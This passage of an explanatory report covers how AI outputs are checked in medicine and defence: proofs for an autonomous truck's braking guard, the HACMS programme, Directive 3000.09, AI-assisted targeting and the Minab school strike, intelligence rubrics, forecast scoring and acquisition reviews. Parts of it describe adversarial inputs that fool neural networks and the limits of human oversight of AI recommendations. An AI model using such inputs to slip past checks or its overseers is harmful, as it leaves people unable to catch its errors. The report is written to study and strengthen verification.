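The doctor then decides whether the patient should take apixaban at all. The fall makes bleeding a greater concern, but the doctor judges that her risk of stroke is higher. The doctor discusses this with her and signs the prescription.

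| Check | Error it caught | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule dose check | 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg | Her recorded age, weight and creatinine |
| Proved contraindication rule | None for this patient | The drug list |
| Source matching | A missing fall and a missing test | The record |
| Doctor's decision | None in the draft | The drug list and what she mentioned |

The checks miss an error in the patient's drug list, which omits the ibuprofen she has taken for her knees for years. She buys it at a supermarket and doesn't think of it as a medicine, so when a nurse asked on admission, she said she took nothing else. The dose is right, the proof is valid and the summary matches the record, but she goes home to take two drugs that together could cause a serious bleed.

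A second model reading the same record would also miss the patient's over-the-counter painkiller. A pharmacist who asked specifically about such painkillers, or a daughter who brought in the contents of the bathroom cabinet, could catch it. Utah's policy office has proposed that Doctronic ask about them before every apixaban renewal, but the proposed question covers only drugs started recently, which excludes hers.

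## Defence and intelligence uses

An intelligence agency can't ask a foreign army to fill gaps in the record, as a pharmacist can ask a patient, and that army may have planted false evidence. Military checks of AI outputs are also limited because secrecy keeps many qualified reviewers away from the evidence, combat yields little test data, and commanders may have only minutes to decide.

These limits affect four common tasks differently:

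| Task | Proof | Tests | Grading | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon and vehicle control | Limits on commands, isolation of untrusted parts | Performance in trials | How well operators understand the system | Whether to field it and use it |
| Target nomination | That the software blocks listed sites | Dates, coordinates, matches with lists of protected sites | Quality of the evidence | Whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile |
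| Intelligence assessment | Almost nothing | Quotations and dates, forecasts once the outcome is known | Sources, uncertainty, alternatives | The conclusion |
| Acquisition document | Consistency of exact rules | Figures and required clauses | Clarity and completeness | Whether to accept the terms |

### Weapon and vehicle control software

Suppose an army wants a driverless supply truck in which a neural network finds obstacles in camera images and ordinary software controls the brakes. Nobody can specify exactly what a person lying in tall grass looks like, so engineers can't prove that the network will recognise one. They can prove more about a safety check that uses a separate laser sensor to measure the distance to whatever is ahead.

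If the truck travels at speed v, the guard takes T seconds to react and the brakes slow the truck by a metres per second every second, the truck needs this distance to stop:

vT + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time T of 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration a of 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that a guard which reacts to every obstacle at 15 metres or more will stop the truck before it hits a stationary one. But the proof assumes a dry road, and in mud that halves the braking, the truck needs 25 metres. An enemy who knows about the guard could also halt a convoy with cardboard boxes, so stopping isn't always the safe fallback it would be in a warehouse.

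#### Developmental and operational testing

In developmental testing, engineers look for faults in a system while they are still designing it and compare it with its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it helps the troops carry out the mission. A truck could pass every developmental test and fail operational testing because soldiers can't tell when it is about to brake.

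Live tests are often too expensive to establish a low failure rate. If a missile costs $2 million, the 299 failure-free firings needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% would cost about $600 million. Simulated firings are much cheaper, but their results depend on how well the simulator represents the missile, the weather and the enemy.

An enemy also undermines the statistics by looking for cases unlike those in the sample. If the truck's network misreads one image in 1,000, but an enemy finds a pattern of tape that reliably fools it, they can put the tape on every roadblock and that error rate will no longer apply. Keeping the test cases secret stops developers from training a model on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

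#### Arguments supported by evidence

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how separate reviews can miss a danger. The researchers come from the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. In their example, security testers check a robot for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group notices that a slightly altered image could make the robot move dangerously.

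Their remedy is an assurance case, a structured argument that evidence supports a stated claim. The main claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The process has three phases. For the truck, they might look like this:

1. The team prepares by defining where the truck may drive, listing what could go wrong and planning what evidence to collect.
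2. It establishes assurance by arguing, for example, that the truck will stop for people. The evidence could include the proof about the guard, brake tests in mud and attempts to fool both sensors. Officials then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.
3. It maintains assurance by testing again after a software update or a move to different terrain.

Kapusta and colleagues expect clear requirements to get useful systems to troops sooner. That is plausible, because developers who know what evidence officials want can collect it from the start. But under the framework, developers choose their own methods of assessing risk, and even a well-organised argument can omit a hazard. Paying people outside the project to look for omitted hazards would be sensible.

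#### From HACMS to AIQ

The best-known military demonstration of formal proof is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US research agency DARPA began in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). Engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using the seL4 operating-system core to separate the system's parts. Professional hackers then received access to a less critical part of the helicopter's computer, which handled its camera, but could not reach the flight controls from there.

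The engineers proved only some of the helicopter's software correct. That was enough because the proofs mainly had to show that a compromised component could not interfere with the critical ones. The same design suits AI. On the truck, engineers could isolate the neural network so that it could only request a speed and direction, and the guard would pass on or block each request. HACMS does not show, however, that a neural network will choose a sensible route.

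The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" for high-assurance software. Its evidence includes CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with formally verified internal algorithms. Researchers tested several compilers with random programs and found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones but only a handful in CompCert, all in parts that were unverified at the time. In about six years of processor time, they found no case in which the 2011 development version of CompCert produced wrong code.

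The National Academies also explain why proof has not replaced testing. Proof works best for software designed with proof in mind, and armed forces still rely on a lot of old code. A proof can also leave out timing or hardware. An encryption program may follow its specification exactly, yet an attacker could still work out the secret key from how long each calculation takes. Attackers keep finding new methods like this, so a proof that covered the threats known when engineers wrote it may need new assumptions later.

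Another DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), is trying to extend mathematical guarantees to what AI models can do. Its researchers want to combine theory with measurement, so that results on some problems would support firm conclusions about others. If this works, it could reduce the need for live tests. However, a guarantee about a class of problems won't cover a problem that an enemy invents outside that class.

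#### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

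The directive requires rigorous verification and realistic developmental and operational testing. After a system is changed, testers must confirm that its safety features still work. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for manual control. The Pentagon's deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

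The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. It also covers weapons but not every program that influences their use. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer doesn't select its own target, even if the officer took the coordinates from an AI system's list.

### Nominating targets

The US military has relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury. Maven combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that it can suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven with summaries of relevant documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software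 to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

A summary can affect a decision as much as a recommendation does. If Claude left out the only report that a building had changed hands, an officer reading the summary might never look for that report. The military would need to retest for such omissions with each new model. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

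#### The argument over speed

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a similar claim that processes which once took hours or days now take seconds.

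The case for speed is strong when a target can move. If a missile launcher will fire and leave within ten minutes, an hour-long check has the same effect as deciding not to attack, and people may die. False rejects can therefore do serious harm too. AI can also read more reports and images than any staff could, so faster analysis doesn't have to cover less material.

Critics reply that people can't check targets as quickly as software lists them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with success in the war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling officials that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Witnesses made the argument about time to Congress on 16 September. Oliverio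 (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions.

Verifying targets depends on staffing as well as technology. If a proper review takes half an hour, one person can review 16 targets in an eight-hour shift, and 1,000 targets would take about 63 shifts. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

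#### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission attributed it to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. AI's role in the strike has therefore not been established.

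Most accounts agree that the underlying mistake was classifying the school as a military target. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Air Force Times cites satellite images in which a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times reported in March that Central Command officers had taken the classification from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing changes in the images and public information about the school.

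In an October investigation, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

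These accounts can be reconciled, because people could have failed to update the record and Maven could then have passed the mistake on. The remaining dispute is whether staff would have looked more closely at the site if Maven had not recommended it. Anonymous sources can't settle that, particularly since some may want to protect colleagues or a system they support. The records of who examined the target, what they saw and how long they took would be much better evidence.

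#### Checks that use other evidence

Having a second model read the same target database would not have helped, because the database was wrong. Albergotti explains that human reviewers normally confirm targets in the last day or two before a strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. An internet search might also have revealed the mistake, since the school had its own website.

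The Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list long before the war, so there was time for a slower check in peacetime. A program could block the release of any fixed target that lacked a recent, dated comparison of images and a search for schools, hospitals and homes nearby. An analyst could still misread the images, but this rule would stop a record from staying on the list for years only because nobody had looked at it again.

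Even a low error rate in target records can do great harm in a large campaign. If one record in 500 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains two such errors on average, and a list of 13,000 contains 26. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It could test the new checks by running exercises in which some schools are labelled "barracks" and counting how many of these errors the reviewers catch.

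There is little public evidence on whether AI has made targeting more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose when the military introduced early AI targeting, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. This counts against confident claims that AI makes strikes safer. But it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

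Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without an assessment of each strike, the military can't calculate an error rate or tell whether a new tool has changed it. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause has military drawbacks, but it would prevent the same outdated records from leading to another strike while investigators look for the cause.

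### Intelligence assessments

Analysts can't look up whether a neighbouring state's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an attack. US agencies instead have standards for how analysts should reason and write. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out nine standards of analytic tradecraft, which cover sources, uncertainty, the difference between evidence and assumptions, alternatives, relevance, logic, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visual material.

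An agency can turn most of these into a rubric. The scores mean more if a grader also examines how the analyst, or the AI, reached the conclusion:

| Standard | Question about the text | Check of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Does it say how reliable the sources are? | Trace each report back to whoever supplied it |
| Uncertainty | Does it give a probability and the reasons for doubt? | Compare it with the estimates analysts made before drafting |
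| Assumptions | Does it separate reports from inferences? | Remove an assumption and see whether the conclusion survives |
| Alternatives | Does it treat an exercise as a serious possibility? | See whether anyone searched for evidence of one |
| Changes | Does it explain why the judgement has changed? | Compare it with the previous assessment |

The directive also assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. These ranges help readers, and a program could use them to flag a draft that calls an attack "likely" on the first page and gives it a 40% chance on the third.

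An intelligence report can be clear, logical and carefully worded even if its source is lying. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. When secrecy hides an informant's identity from reviewers, they may also mistake several reports from one person for independent confirmation. An agency can reduce this risk by giving each source a code, so that reviewers can tell which reports share a source without learning who it is.

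#### How reliably people apply the standards

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested the standards as a rubric by having fifteen people grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual graders were unreliable even after training, but the average of several grades was much more reliable. The researchers recommend at least three graders for each report.

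A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If r is the reliability of one grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of k grades has a reliability of:

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

For example, if r is 0.4, three graders reach a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and ten reach 0.87. However, this means only that another group of similar graders would give similar scores, and graders who share a mistaken assumption will still agree. The study also didn't test whether reports with high grades made better predictions.

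A model judge could grade every draft, but its scores would need to be compared with those of several experienced analysts. Public tests provide little evidence of how well AI does analysts' secret work. Epoch AI's study, in which no model met the standard for Epoch's employees, is probably closer to that work than an exam is, because its tasks included open-ended research. But the tasks did not include sources trying to deceive the model.

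#### Learning from resolved forecasts

Analysts eventually learn whether some of their predictions came true, and an agency can score those predictions if they were stated with a probability, a deadline and a clear test. For example, "There is a 70% chance that troops will cross the border by 1 June" can be scored on 2 June, but "Tensions may increase" can't be scored because no outcome would prove it wrong.

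The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. An analyst whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time averages 0.16 on them.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts distinguished well between what would happen and what wouldn't, and their main fault was too little confidence. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards improved them. This is good evidence that the accuracy of at least some intelligence work can be measured. However, many of the forecasts were about questions that come up regularly, and an agency may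 have far fewer forecasts about surprise attacks.

Small samples make it hard to spot a bad forecaster. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 30 events an 80% chance, between 20 and 28 of them will usually happen. If a forecaster's 80% predictions come true only 70% of the time, about 21 will happen, which is within the same range. Telling the two forecasters apart with much confidence would take hundreds of forecasts.

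AI systems can make hundreds of forecasts cheaply, but testers must use events that happened after the model's training data ends and keep later news out of its searches. Otherwise the answers may already be in the training data or search results. *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. In its first results, expert forecasters beat the best model. Models have improved a lot since then, so the test's design is now more useful than that ranking.

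Forecasts about conflict are also hard to verify because people act on them. If analysts warn of an attack and the government deters it, the forecast looks wrong even though it served its purpose. Asking about shorter periods can reduce this problem. Before an attack, an army will probably move field hospitals towards the border, so analysts can forecast whether it will do so within two weeks.

Suppose an attack and an exercise seem equally likely at first, and the army would move the hospitals 60% of the time before an attack and 15% of the time for an exercise. If the hospitals move, the probability of an attack rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15), or 80%. But if the army wants its exercise to look like an attack, it might move them for half of its exercises. The probability would then rise to only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55%. An AI that has learned from past exercises could have good reason to report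 80% and still be badly wrong if the army has started to bluff.

For the one-off assessment, analysts should still form their own judgement first and use the AI's draft only to look for evidence and explanations they missed. The analysts' record on earlier forecasts helps readers decide how far to trust them, but it can't show what the foreign leaders have decided.

### Acquisition documents

Buying a weapon involves long documents that set requirements, compare bids and state what each side must deliver. Much of their content is easier to verify than an intelligence assessment because the source is available. A program can confirm that a required clause is present and that prices match across pages. A paper co-written by Schmidt, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, describes comparing such documents with regulations as common work that takes many people. *Leveraging Generative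 AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages* (2025) explores using language models for similar checks.

An error can be expensive without endangering anyone. Breaking Defense reports that losing bidders protest so often that managers add three months to their schedules for the delay. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, August 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a company alleges that the Army used AI improperly to award a contract. The allegation alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong, but the Army could answer it more easily if its records showed what the AI did and what officials checked.

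*Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (Divergent Options, 2026), by the independent researcher Andreas Ehstand, gives an invented example of this problem. A supplier may change delivery dates "only with written approval of the contracting authority", but the AI writes in its summary that dates "may be adjusted". The sentence looks reasonable, so an official signs, and months later nobody can show whether anyone compared it with the contract.

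Ehstand offers two ways to prevent this:

| | Record every review | Check critical terms closely |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents | All AI-assisted ones above a set value or risk | All of the highest-value contracts, a sample of the others |
| What happens | Reviewers record the version they saw, what they compared with which source, what they decided and who released it | Someone other than the drafter compares conditions, exceptions, approval powers and delivery duties with the source |
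| Main benefit | Others can see what reviewers say they checked | Attention goes to the terms that could change an obligation |
| Main risk | People tick boxes without checking | Errors elsewhere get no extra attention |

Under the first option, someone who only read the document would have to write "observed only". The record would not prove that a check took place or worked, and Ehstand warns that allies could take years to agree on a format. One organisation could introduce the second option by itself, but its reviewers would still need time to do it. The article recommends neither option and cites no trial of either. The first option uses terms from Ehstand's own draft proposal to an internet standards body.

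The second option would be more likely to catch the missing approval before anyone signs, and its cost can be small relative to the risk. Suppose a comparison costs $200, one summary in 50 has lost an important condition, and the reviewer finds 80% of those errors. The comparison then prevents 0.016 errors per document, so it is worth doing if such an error costs more than $12,500 on average, leaving aside the cost of corrections and false alarms. In many defence contracts, the error would cost well over that amount.

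Sampling gives weaker protection. If the summaries of five out of 500 smaller contracts omit a condition and reviewers check 50 at random, they have a 59% chance of missing all five. A program could mark words such as "only", "unless" and "except" in every source so that a reviewer can see whether the summary keeps each condition. Some conditions use none of these words, which is a reason to read the full source for the largest contracts.

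An organisation could combine the two options by requiring a short record only when someone compares critical terms. The record could list the clauses compared and any corrections, which would be harder to fake than a tick beside "checked". If the reviewer of a secret contract has clearance for the summary but not for an annex that contains the exceptions, they should record that the comparison is incomplete and send it to someone who can read both.
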